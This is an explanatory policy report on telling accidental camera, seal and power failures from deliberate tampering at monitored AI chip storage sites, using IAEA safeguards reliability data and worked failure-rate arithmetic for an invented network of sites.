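# Telling accidental monitoring failures from deliberate tampering at AI chip storage sites

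## What is watched at an AI chip storage site and what can go wrong

An AI chip storage site is a building where a state keeps AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, switched off and under international monitoring. The host is the state or company on whose premises the chips are stored. An international inspectorate installs cameras and seals and uses their records to judge whether the chips have stayed in place. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported such a site, but researchers have drafted agreements that could lead to them. These researchers often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model because it has monitored civilian nuclear material in this way for decades.

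Suppose that a camera over a row of sealed crates at one such site goes dark at 2 a.m. and comes back at 8 a.m. The host says that a power supply burned out and a technician replaced it. This is plausible, but a host that had used the six hours to remove a crate would say the same thing. The outage was an accidental failure if the part simply wore out, and tampering if somebody caused it deliberately.

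The inspectorate can accuse an innocent host, or it can believe a false explanation and miss a removal. With the same evidence, a more suspicious inspectorate makes more false accusations and a more trusting one misses more removals, so only better evidence reduces both errors. An undated working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, says that an agreement whose members treat every technical bug as a deliberate violation will soon collapse under false alarms, while a cheat who can pass off anomalies as malfunctions has less reason to hold back. The same dilemma arises at storage sites, although the draft is about data centres in operation, where the anomaly is a failed digital check rather than a camera outage.

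### Why states would store chips under watch

AI chips are much easier to guard than AI software because they are physical objects that people can count. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a state could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a model, since the largest open models fit into about a terabyte.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for gathering up AI chips. It is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the most advanced AI development. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body within 120 days. The host would hand over a register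 of chip types, quantities and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors, "tamper-proof cameras" and measurements of power and network traffic could then show what the chips were doing.

Most of those chips would stay in use. Storage becomes relevant under a fallback in Article VII. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how chips are used, the host must power them off, and inspectors or other approved means must continually verify that they stay off. Barnett describes the same last resort, in which states switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Sealed crates are an extrapolation, since Article VII lists cameras but not seals, and powered-off hardware could stay in its racks. But rack space in a data centre is expensive, so a host whose chips must sit idle for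 years would have good reason to pack them away.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five included tamper-proof cameras, but only the Scher draft, which Barnett co-wrote, included consolidating chips into monitored facilities, so there is no consensus on consolidation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier report from the same institute as the Scher draft, describes a simpler version that states could adopt at once, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave.

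Cameras matter at storage sites because inspectors can't be there all the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including at chip storage sites, as deployable today, but also as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Many of the alternatives don't work when a chip is switched off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, sets out six layers of verification. Three of these are security features on the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for things like power draw. A stored chip draws no power, so a power sensor gives the same reading whether the chip is in its crate or has been removed from the site. That leaves the paper's other three layers, which are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, along with any monitoring equipment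 the inspectorate can install on site.

The draft treaty counts broken chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, but neither its article on consolidation nor its article on chip use has a matching rule for broken cameras. A dispute over a broken camera would presumably go to the treaty's general dispute process. Article VII's remedy for inadequate monitoring is to switch the chips off, but chips at a storage site are already off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on much the same remedy when they call complete shutdown reliable in the worst case. That may well be right for a running data centre, but shutdown does not prevent someone from removing stored chips with a forklift.

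Other texts come closer to the problem. Baker and colleagues scored each mechanism on its rate of false alarms, among other things, and included an appendix on how to act on ambiguous findings. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that all verification tools are imperfect and that states will often have to combine them so that one makes up for another's weakness. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* addresses the problem most directly. It says that before a system goes live, its builders should test it to learn what its typical false alarms look like and where they come from, and the parties should agree on a procedure, with rising levels of disclosure and investigation, that always ends in a finding of technical error or of malice. The testing is plainly a good idea, but it is much less clear that any procedure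 can always end in a finding.

### Cameras, seals and the unbroken record

The inspectorate counts the chips carefully once. To avoid recounting, it then relies on an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved, swapped or altered them since. Nuclear inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. It saves a lot of work, but a single gap can undermine it. After a six-hour gap in the record, the inspectorate no longer knows whether the crates are the same ones, even if nothing happened during that time.

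A monitoring camera differs from an ordinary security camera mainly in how hard it is to fool. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the IAEA puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering. For remote checks on chip sites, it recommends cameras with a cryptographic identity stored in the hardware, so that an inspector can confirm which device recorded the footage. It also recommends placing each camera in view of at least one other. The draft treaty's term, "tamper-proof", is too strong, because a determined host can always smash a camera, but good design ensures that doing so leaves a trace.

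A seal likewise shows whether anyone has opened a container or a door but does little to stop them. An inspector has to visit a simple seal to read it, while an electronic seal also signals an opening as it happens. Seals and cameras partly make up for each other's limits. An intact seal is good evidence that a crate has stayed shut, but it may be no evidence of where the crate has been, so the inspectorate needs the camera for that.

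The equipment also records state-of-health data, which cover its power, temperature, storage, clock and casing. These data are the first thing to check when a host blames a monitoring failure on a power supply.

Four kinds of event can break the record, where "event" means any interruption, whatever its cause. In a camera outage, a camera delivers no usable picture for a time, perhaps because a part wore out, or because someone cut a cable or hung a tarpaulin in front of the lens. A power cut can darken the whole hall at once. Batteries will cover a short one, but the host normally controls the mains supply. A seal alarm means that an electronic seal has signalled an opening or that an inspector has found a seal broken, and a careless forklift driver can cause either. In a loss of data, the camera may have worked perfectly, but a memory card then failed or somebody wiped it. Any of the four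 can be accidental or deliberate, and the two can look identical at first from the inspectorate's headquarters.

### An invented site for the arithmetic

No real site exists yet, so all calculations here use an invented one. It holds 50,000 accelerators in 625 sealed crates of 80. Twenty camera systems monitor the crates, and the site is one of 30 of the same size.

With one seal per crate, the 30 sites together have 600 camera systems, 18,750 seals and 1.5 million accelerators. A network of this size is large but realistic. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and more than 23,000 seals. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, so the invented sites would hold about 7 percent of it. Some of the 600 camera systems will fail every year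 even if nobody cheats.

If the cameras divide the hall evenly and their views do not overlap, each covers about 31 crates, so when one goes dark, the status of about 2,500 accelerators is uncertain. Overlapping views would reduce that number, which is a good reason to pay for them.

A host that took a single crate of 80 accelerators would take only 0.16 percent of the stock, but if each accelerator is equivalent to one H100, that is five times the amount that the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a declared facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to carry out a training run of 10^24 operations, the size the treaty forbids outright. Eighty would need about five months. The crate is also worth about $2.5 million at the 2025 price, so an employee or an ordinary thief might want it too, and a missing crate would not by itself prove that the host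 state had ordered the theft.

How many missing chips would matter also depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators, while a cluster of just a few can run the finished model. Training at the lower figure would require getting 125 crates past the cameras, but secretly running an existing dangerous model would require only part of one crate.

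### How chips differ from nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors can detect plutonium and spent reactor fuel by their radiation, which a detector at a door can pick up and an instrument can often measure through the wall of a container. Uranium is a weaker source and easier to shield, so it is harder to detect. A chip that is switched off emits nothing that would reveal it, and it cannot report its position. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a method that locates a chip by timing its replies to servers at known places, but they point out that it only works once the chip is installed and networked. It therefore cannot locate chips stored in a warehouse.

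Chips' small size also makes the inspectorate's job harder. One accelerator fits in a rucksack, whereas a spent fuel assembly is so heavy and radioactive that moving it takes a crane and a shielded cask. But chips can be counted exactly. At a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or a solution, the measured inventory never exactly matches the records, whereas a crate should hold exactly 80 accelerators with known serial numbers.

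Plutonium keeps for generations, but Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically work for only a few years, so a host that steals some has to use them fairly soon. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, so stolen chips would become more useful for a while even as they aged.

A fake with the right sticker can pass for a real chip. Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell what a chip does from its outward characteristics. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting AI servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men had thousands of non-working replica servers placed where a Southeast Asian company was supposedly storing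 its purchases, after the real servers had gone to China. Before US government inspectors visited, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and put them on the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this, which is some reason to use cameras at storage sites.

That man, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). This was an export-control case, and the checks were an audit and an inspection, with no treaty or inspectorate's seals. But a state would have far better means of making replicas than a broker.

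A recount after a gap in the record therefore can't establish that the original chips are still there. Finding 80 objects with the correct serial numbers in a crate shows only that the labels are present. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then switching a chip on and having it prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key. This is a stronger test than any label, although Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted such a key could make a chip appear to be where it is not. The test is also slow. After the six-hour failure of one camera at the example site, the inspectorate would have up to 2,500 accelerators to unpack, connect and test. It could instead test a sample, or try to work out what happened from the traces the failure left.

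## How often monitoring equipment fails by accident

An inspectorate can notice that a site has too many failures only if it knows how many to expect. There is no chip storage site to learn from, so the best guide is the IAEA's experience in nuclear plants. The agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA has published far less about how often this equipment breaks, and its most useful figure is over ten years old.

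### The 150-month target

That figure comes from the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015). The agency wrote the report for its Board of Governors and restricted its distribution, but a third party has put a copy online. The IAEA measured reliability by the mean time between failures, the total operating time of all the devices divided by the number of failures in that time. Digital surveillance systems, electronic seals and unattended monitoring systems all exceeded the target of 150 months. Unattended monitoring systems are instruments, mostly radiation detectors, that run in a plant with no inspector present.

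A mean of 150 months, or twelve and a half years, between failures means that with 150 systems running, one fails each month on average. It doesn't mean that a single camera lasts that long. A device retired in working order after eight years adds eight years of operation to the total and no failure, and the agency replaced more than 200 old cameras and systems in 2014 alone.

At the end of 2014, the IAEA had 1,354 cameras connected to 785 surveillance systems at 263 facilities in 35 states. Its target was no more than one failure per 150 months of operation. In a year, 785 systems run for a total of 9,420 months, so the IAEA could have had about 63 failures, more than one a week, and still met its target. The true number was probably lower, because the systems beat the target by a margin the IAEA didn't state and because the agency started the year with only 612 systems.

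The agency's maintenance figures allow a rough check. In 2014 its technicians made 35 trips, totalling 361 days, to install, replace or maintain cameras. That is well short of the 63 failures the target allowed, and much of the time must have gone on planned replacements. Either there were fewer failures than that, or technicians fixed several on one trip, or somebody closer to the site did some of the repairs.

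### Single cameras fail more often than systems

The IAEA credited its results to redundancy, meaning that a spare component takes over when another breaks. A surveillance system with two cameras on the same scene fails only when both stop working, so a single camera may break much more often than once every 150 months.

How often two cameras are out of order at once depends largely on how long repairs take. Suppose each camera works for 27 months on average and then waits three months for a technician. Each camera then breaks down once every 30 months and is out of order a tenth of the time. One of the two breaks down every 15 months on average, and one time in ten the other is already out of order. Both are therefore out of order at once about every 150 months, which would match the IAEA's target even though neither camera is especially good. If the technician came within a week, this would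 happen only about once in 130 years.

This assumes that the two cameras break independently. A failure in a shared power supply or a bug in their software can stop both at once.

The IAEA's figures don't show what its redundancy consisted of. With 1,354 cameras in 785 systems, at least 216 systems must have had only one camera, so some of the backup components were presumably power supplies or storage. An inspectorate would have to count failures in the same way to compare its own record with the IAEA's 150 months. If it logged every dead camera as a failure, its equipment could look ten times worse than the IAEA's even if it were just as reliable.

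IAEA staff were already studying camera reliability when surveillance cameras used film. Hooper and Kerr (1984), in *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*, estimated the reliability of single cameras and of camera systems, and discussed how the time needed to repair one camera affects the system. They assumed that a working camera is equally likely to fail in any month, whatever its age. They also compared measuring a camera's life by time and by the number of frames taken, and concluded that frames were the more useful measure.

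A film camera's moving parts wear a little with every picture, and a camera that takes a picture every five minutes takes four times as many as an identical one that takes a picture every twenty. Digital equipment has fewer moving parts, but its memory also wears out with use. Two chip sites with the same cameras could therefore have different failure rates because one hall is busier and its cameras record more.

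GAO's *New And Better Equipment Being Made Available For International Nuclear Safeguards* (1984), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that neither the United States nor the IAEA had criteria for deciding whether safeguards equipment was adequate. It noted that an instrument could be accurate enough but still too heavy, fragile or complex to use in the field. Of the 21 types of equipment the United States had developed for the IAEA, inspectors were not using four and did not expect to.

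Video later replaced film. In an undated article on the IAEA's move from analogue to digital video, Nuclear Engineering International listed "hoped-for improvements in system reliability" among the reasons, which suggests the analogue systems had been a disappointment. Some early digital cameras also failed in service around 2000, after passing their trials. The 150-month record of 2014 came after decades of trouble with earlier equipment, and a new inspectorate shouldn't assume it could match that record in its first year.

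### From months to percentages

A year later the agency changed its measure to "availability". In its implementation report for 2015, the IAEA (2016) stated that its equipment had exceeded a goal of 99 percent. By 2024 the target was 99.9 percent, and the IAEA reported meeting it. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, reports that the equipment exceeded that target.

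The IAEA defines availability as one minus the number of system failures divided by the number of system uses, so an outage of an hour and an outage of three months count the same. An availability of 99.9 percent therefore doesn't limit each system to less than nine hours of outage a year, as it would if availability had its usual meaning, the share of time that a machine is working.

The definition also doesn't specify what counts as a "use". The percentage covers portable detectors that an inspector takes to a plant and brings back, and for these the meaning is fairly obvious. It is much less obvious for a camera that runs day and night, where a use might be a day, a month or the whole interval between two inspections. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), a chapter published by the European safeguards research association ESARDA, requires a device to work without failure for as long as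 the inspector is away, and gives three months as an example.

The failure rate depends heavily on how long a "use" is. If a use is a day, 99.9 percent reliability means one failure in 1,000 days, or about 33 months, which is far worse than the old target. If a use is a month, it means one failure in 1,000 months, and if a use is three months, one in 3,000 months. So the percentages alone don't show whether the equipment has improved since 2014.

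The equipment may well have become more reliable. By mid-2025 the IAEA had almost finished replacing its old cameras, and it credits its results to modular design and preventive maintenance as well as redundancy. The number of systems had also grown, to 863 by the end of 2015, which at 150 months between failures would mean up to 69 failures a year. But the IAEA gives no count of failures alongside its percentage. Another inspectorate would need one to work out a base rate, meaning how often a given kind of event happens when nobody is cheating.

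### Missed inspection goals

The IAEA used to report how often its inspectors failed to confirm that everything was still there, whatever the reason. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, compared its reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015 in *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, published the paper.

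In 2000 the agency graded each facility against two goals. The quantity goal required enough inspection to conclude that nobody had diverted a bomb's worth of material over an accounting period, usually a year. The timeliness goal required checks at regular intervals during the year, so that inspectors would detect a sudden removal soon after it happened. A camera failure probably affects the timeliness goal most directly, because it leaves part of an interval unmonitored.

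The agency fully met its timeliness goal at 309 of the 352 facilities in Heinonen's tables and fell at least partly short at the other 43, or 12 percent. It did somewhat worse at power reactors, falling short on timeliness at 15 percent of them and on quantity at 14 percent. It did no better at the 276 facilities holding material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation, where it fell short on timeliness at 15 percent and on quantity at 12 percent.

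Heinonen stresses that a missed goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. When the agency missed one, it confirmed the result, looked for the reason and asked the state to correct the problem. It then judged how much the failure mattered for its overall conclusion about that state.

Some missed goals also had causes other than broken equipment. Heinonen gives no breakdown of causes, but the remedies he mentions include better cooperation from state authorities and plant operators and new verification methods, along with more rugged instruments. So the 12 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of facilities where equipment failures made the agency miss its timeliness goal that year, and the true share is probably lower.

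Later reports gave less and less of this detail. The report for 2000 analysed the reasons for each missed goal without naming the facility or the country. The 2010 report gave only the number of facilities where the agency had met its objectives. In the largest group of states, it met them at 151 of the 163 power reactors it evaluated, but at only 23 of 31 conversion and fuel fabrication plants. The report for 2015 gave no such figures. Heinonen accepts that part of the change came from a new approach to inspections, but he complains that outsiders can no longer judge how the problems the agency reports affect its conclusions.

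The agency must protect confidential information about the plants it inspects, and a chip inspectorate would have the same duty. But the report for 2000 shows that an inspectorate can publish the causes of its equipment failures without identifying the hosts.

### What the example site could expect

If a camera system fails on average once every 150 months, the 20 systems at the example site would have 20 × 12 ÷ 150 = 1.6 failures a year, and the 600 systems at all 30 sites would have 48. Without overlapping cameras, each failure would leave about 2,500 accelerators out of view, so the inspectorate would lose sight of about 120,000 accelerators, or 8 percent of the total, at some point each year. The seals on the crates might still be intact.

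If every crate also had an equally reliable electronic seal, the 625 seals at one site would have 50 failures a year, and the 18,750 seals in the whole network would have 1,500. The table shows how these numbers change under the different readings of the IAEA's 99.9 percent.

| Assumed reliability | Camera system failures a year, one site | Camera system failures a year, 30 sites | Electronic seal failures a year, one site |
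|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent, if a use is one day | 7.3 | 219 | 228 |
| 150 months between failures | 1.6 | 48 | 50 |
| 99.9 percent, if a use is one month | 0.24 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 99.9 percent, if a use is three months | 0.08 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 90. The 150-month figure is the safest to plan with because it is the only one whose meaning is clear, but it is a target for equipment from 2014 rather than a measured rate.

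Chance alone can also spread failures unevenly across sites. If failures strike at random at the 150-month rate, about six of the 30 sites will have no camera system failures in a given year, while two or three will have four or more. In about half of all years, at least one site will have five or more, when the average is a third of that number. That site's host will look suspicious even if it has done nothing, and how far the inspectorate should hold the record against it depends on the other evidence.

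Even over short periods, failures are common at a site with many camera systems. A single system that fails on average once every 150 months has a 98 percent chance of working throughout an inspector's three-month absence. The chance that all 20 systems at a site will do so is only 67 percent, so inspectors would find at least one newly failed system on about one visit in three.

The seals would create much more work than the cameras. Fifty failures a year at a single site is almost one a week, and the IAEA has little experience with remotely monitored seals on this scale. At the end of 2015 it was collecting data remotely from 456 electronic seals worldwide, whereas the example site alone would have 625. The agency verified about 23,000 seals that year, so most of them must have been of other kinds or had no remote link.

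The site could reduce electronic seal failures by putting electronic seals only on the doors and simple seals on the crates. With ten sealed doors, it would have fewer than one such failure a year. Inspectors would have to visit to check the crates, but this is a little easier now that the IAEA uses a simple seal they can verify on the spot instead of sending it back to headquarters.

The agency also has equipment for guarding many containers at once. In 2014 it authorised a radio-linked seal meant for large arrays of stored material. More recently it introduced a laser curtain that detects anyone entering a defined area, which it calls an efficient alternative to sealing each cask. By the end of 2024 it had installed the curtains at five facilities in four states. A few of them could replace hundreds of seals at a chip site, but each breakdown would leave many more crates unguarded.

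### False alarms and power cuts

When a seal fails, the inspectorate can no longer use it to check whether a crate has been opened. In a false alarm, a seal that still works signals an opening that never took place. The inspectorate then has what looks like direct evidence of a violation, and someone has to check the crate. It is unclear from the IAEA's reports whether a seal that raises a false alarm counts as failed, so the 50 seal failures a year may not include any false alarms.

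A site with 625 seals could have many false alarms even if each seal rarely raised one. At an assumed rate of one per seal every ten years, the site would have about 62 a year and the whole network almost 1,900. To keep the site to one a month, each seal would have to average 52 years between false alarms. An inspectorate choosing a seal should therefore ask the maker for the false alarm rate as well as the time between failures, because a seal that rarely fails may still raise false alarms often.

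Failure counts also leave out errors that nobody has noticed. A seal may fail to register an opening, or a camera may run normally with its lens out of focus, and the equipment still appears to be in order.

Power cuts need a separate count, because one cut can stop every camera in the hall. If we assume that each site has a power cut that outlasts its batteries once every five years, the network would have six such cuts a year. Together they would stop 120 camera systems, compared with 48 that failed by themselves. Power cuts would therefore be the main cause of camera outages but would account for few of the incidents. The inspectorate should record both numbers, because a host with one bad power cut would otherwise seem to have had 20 separate failures.

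### Why chip sites could do better or worse

Chip storage sites are in some ways easier on monitoring equipment than the nuclear plants where IAEA equipment has to work. Radiation in those plants can damage electronics, and some IAEA cameras sit under water. A chip storage hall is dry and free of radiation, and the host has its own reasons to keep the temperature steady. Little moves in the hall, so equipment that records mainly when something happens should last longer if wear depends on use, as Hooper and Kerr found for film cameras.

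Remote links should also help prevent failures. The IAEA says that sending data to headquarters helps it spot declining performance early, so technicians can replace a part before it fails. Its equipment has also kept working in hard conditions. In Ukraine, where inspectors have had trouble reaching some facilities, the agency says cameras, seals and other monitors have been vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge.

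But the IAEA has an organisation to support its equipment, which a new inspectorate would lack. In 2014 it sent out more than 8,000 pieces of equipment for its field work. By June 2025 its register of safeguards equipment, laboratory instruments and software listed about 55,600 active items, which had cost over €259 million. Even so, the agency expects that from the late 2020s it will need more money for replacements than it has received in the past. A chip inspectorate with a similar shortage would have to use old cameras for longer.

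It would probably also buy all its equipment at about the same time. Hooper and Kerr's assumption of a constant risk of failure would then fit poorly, because new devices often have early faults and devices of the same age tend to wear out together. The network might have far more than 48 camera system failures in its first year, fewer for some years after that, and then more again as the systems wear out. A faulty software update could also stop all 600 systems on the same day.

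The host controls how soon a technician can reach the equipment to repair it. In the earlier example of two cameras, if the technician took six months to arrive instead of three, both cameras would be dark at the same time about once every 91 months instead of every 150. The host could cause this delay without touching the equipment, for example by issuing visas slowly.

Trials before the agreement took effect would give the inspectorate failure rates for its own equipment, but they would have to be large. At 150 months between failures, 100 camera systems would take 15 months to produce ten failures. Ten is still a small sample, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 80 and 310 months. The example site alone would need more than six years to record ten failures, while the 30 sites together would need ten or eleven weeks. The inspectorate would therefore need the hosts' consent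 to pool the failure records from all their sites.

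## What the first signs of a failure can show

When a camera goes dark at a chip storage site, the first person to investigate will probably be an analyst at the inspectorate's headquarters, perhaps thousands of kilometres away. Inspectors have to reach the site before they can open the camera or count the crates. In the first hours, the analyst has only what the equipment sent before, during and after the event, and what outsiders can find out independently, such as whether the nearest town also lost power.

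This can be enough to test the host's explanation. In the earlier example, a camera is dark from 2 to 8 a.m., and the host blames a burnt-out power supply. A camera of the type the IAEA uses has its own batteries, so it should have kept taking pictures after the supply burned out. If its last status message, at 1:50 a.m., showed a full battery and no fault, the host's explanation is at best incomplete. If the messages showed the battery draining since the previous afternoon, the explanation fits, and the inspectorate should ask itself why nobody reacted.

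### Equipment that records its own breakdown

The best public model for such equipment is the IAEA's current camera, the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS). The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), a handbook from when the camera was in final testing, describes most of its design.

*Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) reports that NGSS cameras can run for extended periods without outside power, but gives no number of hours. An older IAEA system for up to six cameras had a backup supply that lasted about 48 hours. A battery keeps a camera recording after the power fails, so the loss of power and the loss of the camera can be timed separately. Without one, the camera stops when the power does, and a power cut looks the same as a smashed camera.

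The camera also sends state-of-health data, which the IAEA requires its equipment to authenticate. NGSS can do this with digital signatures. The camera uses a secret key stored inside it to compute a short code from each message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that camera unaltered. A signature alone wouldn't reveal that someone had resent an old message, so each message also needs a counter or a timestamp. A counter would also reveal missing messages.

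Computers at IAEA headquarters collect these data every night. Technicians normally review them daily, although the IAEA allows a delay of up to three working days. That may be quick enough for spent nuclear fuel, but a six-hour outage could begin and end between two nightly collections, so no one would notice it until the camera was working again. At a chip site, where a forklift can take away a crate in minutes, the inspectorate would want a status message every few minutes and an automatic alarm when one failed to arrive. At one message every ten minutes, the 600 camera systems at the 30 invented sites would send 86,400 a day, too many for people to read but easy for software to check.

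The casing of an IAEA camera records details of tampering, according to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*. In the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), an electronically sealed core protects the sensitive parts and the data. Others, such as the host's technicians, can replace modules outside the core without casting doubt on the pictures. So if the host's technician did change a power module at 7:30 a.m., that could be a legitimate repair, and the casing record should show that nobody touched the core.

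An NGSS camera can store its pictures itself or forward them to a unit elsewhere on the site, which stores them and passes them on to headquarters if there is a remote link. Cameras at a chip site should do both. *Containment and Surveillance* explains that if the protected part of a device has its own power and storage and signs its data on the spot, no data is lost when a cable or the mains supply fails, and the inspectorate can tolerate breakdowns in the ordinary commercial parts around it. An analyst can then treat most broken links as routine repairs and reserve suspicion for failures inside the protected part.

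Under IAEA rules, only "verification data", such as images and seal readings, may support a conclusion about a facility. State-of-health data, such as battery and casing readings, mainly help technicians plan repairs, though the IAEA can add some of them to the verification data if they matter enough. This rule would suit a chip inspectorate badly, because battery and casing readings may be the main evidence in a dispute over a failed camera. A chip inspectorate should therefore keep these readings as carefully as the images, and for as long.

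A signature shows that a particular camera recorded a particular scene, but not that the crates in the scene still contain chips. It also doesn't help when the hall is dark or something blocks the lens.

### Camera outages

A camera may have stopped, or it may be working normally but taking pictures that show nothing useful. An analyst can tell which by checking whether its status messages are still arriving.

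If a camera sends a black picture, the likely innocent causes are failed lamps, a dirty lens, or a stack of crates or a parked forklift in front of the camera. Somebody may also have switched off the lights or blocked the view on purpose. A single black picture won't show which of these happened, but the neighbouring cameras are much more helpful. If the lights went out, every camera in that part of the hall should show darkness from the same moment. If something blocked one lens, the other pictures stay bright, and a camera with an overlapping view may show the object and the person who put it there. It is harder to show that this person meant to block the view. The time of day, the host's delivery records, and the host's reaction when the inspectorate asks for the object to be moved all help a little.

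The IAEA has worked on both loss of light and objects in front of the lens. Its software scans incoming pictures for black scenes and its data centre checks for missing ones, so nobody has to watch hours of dark footage. Because a loss of light makes surveillance inconclusive, the agency developed a battery-powered LED lamp as a backup. The IAEA handbook lists a laser range finder for objects in front of the lens, but the device was still under development in 2011 and was meant for the cameras that NGSS has since replaced.

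When the status messages have stopped too, the camera or its connection has failed. Innocent causes include a worn power supply, overheating, a software crash and a loose connector. Many of these show up in earlier status messages. An overheating camera should report rising temperatures for hours or days, and one with a failing supply should report that it has switched to its battery. Signs of interference would include a casing alarm shortly before the failure, or final pictures of somebody approaching the camera with no work order to explain it. If a camera was working normally at 1:50 and silent at 2:00, the analyst has learned very little about the cause, because electronics sometimes fail without warning.

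How much the last pictures can show depends on how often the camera takes them. NGSS cameras take up to one a second, but only one every ten minutes or less often where little happens. Fournier quotes the head of the IAEA's surveillance team as saying that longer intervals are acceptable in storage areas if moving the material takes a crane. In a chip storage hall, moving a crate takes only a forklift. The IAEA chooses an interval well below the shortest time in which material could be removed, so that at least two pictures show any movement and its direction. If a forklift could lift a crate and leave the camera's view in two minutes, the camera would need to take a picture at least once a minute. With a ten-minute interval, the last picture before a failure could be almost ten minutes old and show an empty hall regardless of what happened after it was taken.

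Several cameras may fail at once because of a common cause, meaning one fault or act that disables them all. To look for one, the analyst should compare the failures with the wiring diagram and the floor plan. If three cameras that stop together share a cable or a network switch, a fault in it would explain the event. If they share only a view of the same row of crates, the analyst has good reason to be suspicious, though how unlikely a coincidence is depends on the cameras' failure rates. The comparison only works if the wiring diagram is right, so inspectors should check it when they install the equipment and not rely on a drawing that the host supplies after the event.

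### Power cuts

Storms, grid faults, planned maintenance and tripped circuit breakers can cut power to a building. An analyst can check some of these causes without the host's help. Weather reports record storms, and a grid failure that cuts power to a whole town is hard to invent. When only the storage hall loses power, the inspectorate has to rely much more on what the host tells it.

The power cut may be narrower still and affect only the circuit that feeds the monitoring equipment. The cameras keep taking pictures on battery power, and these show whether the lights in the hall are still on. If the lights are on but the cameras have lost their mains supply, a breaker could have tripped on that one circuit, or someone could have deliberately switched it off at the switchboard.

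The analyst can also check how the batteries behaved. Twenty batteries of the same age and type should take over the moment the mains fails and run down at about the same time. If all the cameras stop within an hour or two of each other on the second day, a long power cut would explain it. If they all stop in the same second as the mains, none of the batteries took over, and the earlier state-of-health data should show why. Perhaps the batteries were old and the inspectorate had put off replacing them. If the data showed 20 healthy batteries the day before, wear is not a believable explanation.

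The IAEA keeps a report of a failed backup battery confidential until technicians have dealt with it, since anyone who read it would know that the equipment was vulnerable to a power cut. A chip inspectorate that relies on the host's technicians for repairs would have trouble doing the same, because asking them to change a battery would reveal that it is weak. The inspectorate could avoid this by having them change all the batteries on a fixed schedule.

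A chip site needs battery-powered lamps as well as battery-powered cameras, or the cameras will record only black images when mains power fails. When Chornobyl, the site of the 1986 nuclear accident in Ukraine, was running on emergency diesel generators in March 2022, the operator couldn't maintain normal lighting, according to the IAEA's *Update 17* (2022). Electronic seals don't need light and run on their own batteries, so they may be the only equipment still producing evidence during a power failure.

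The cause of a power cut can take weeks to establish, even with inspectors nearby. On 4 July 2025, Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant lost all off-site power for the ninth time since Russia's invasion. Its emergency generators started automatically and ran for almost four hours. The Ukrainian regulator told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the line had disconnected during air raid alarms, which had forced staff at a substation to take shelter. IAEA staff did not learn until they visited the substation on 1 August that falling debris from an intercepted drone had set off a device that protects against excess voltage (IAEA 2025). The regulator's account was true but left out the cause, and a host's first explanation of a failure at a chip site may be just as innocently incomplete.

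When many devices stop transmitting, the loss of signal alone doesn't show the cause. In July 2026, more than two-thirds of the radiation monitoring stations outside the same plant seemed to have stopped transmitting "because of power losses or damage", according to the Arms Control Association's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*. These were radiation monitors, not safeguards cameras, but a camera with a dead battery and one hit by a shell would also look the same to an analyst in Vienna.

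An area-wide blackout makes tampering a less likely explanation, because it would be a costly and conspicuous way to disable the monitoring in one hall. But the host state may own the grid, and its government could order a blackout. It could also take advantage of one caused by a storm.

### Seal alarms

The IAEA's main electronic seal sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second. When the pulses stop getting through, the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. The duration is often the most useful of these.

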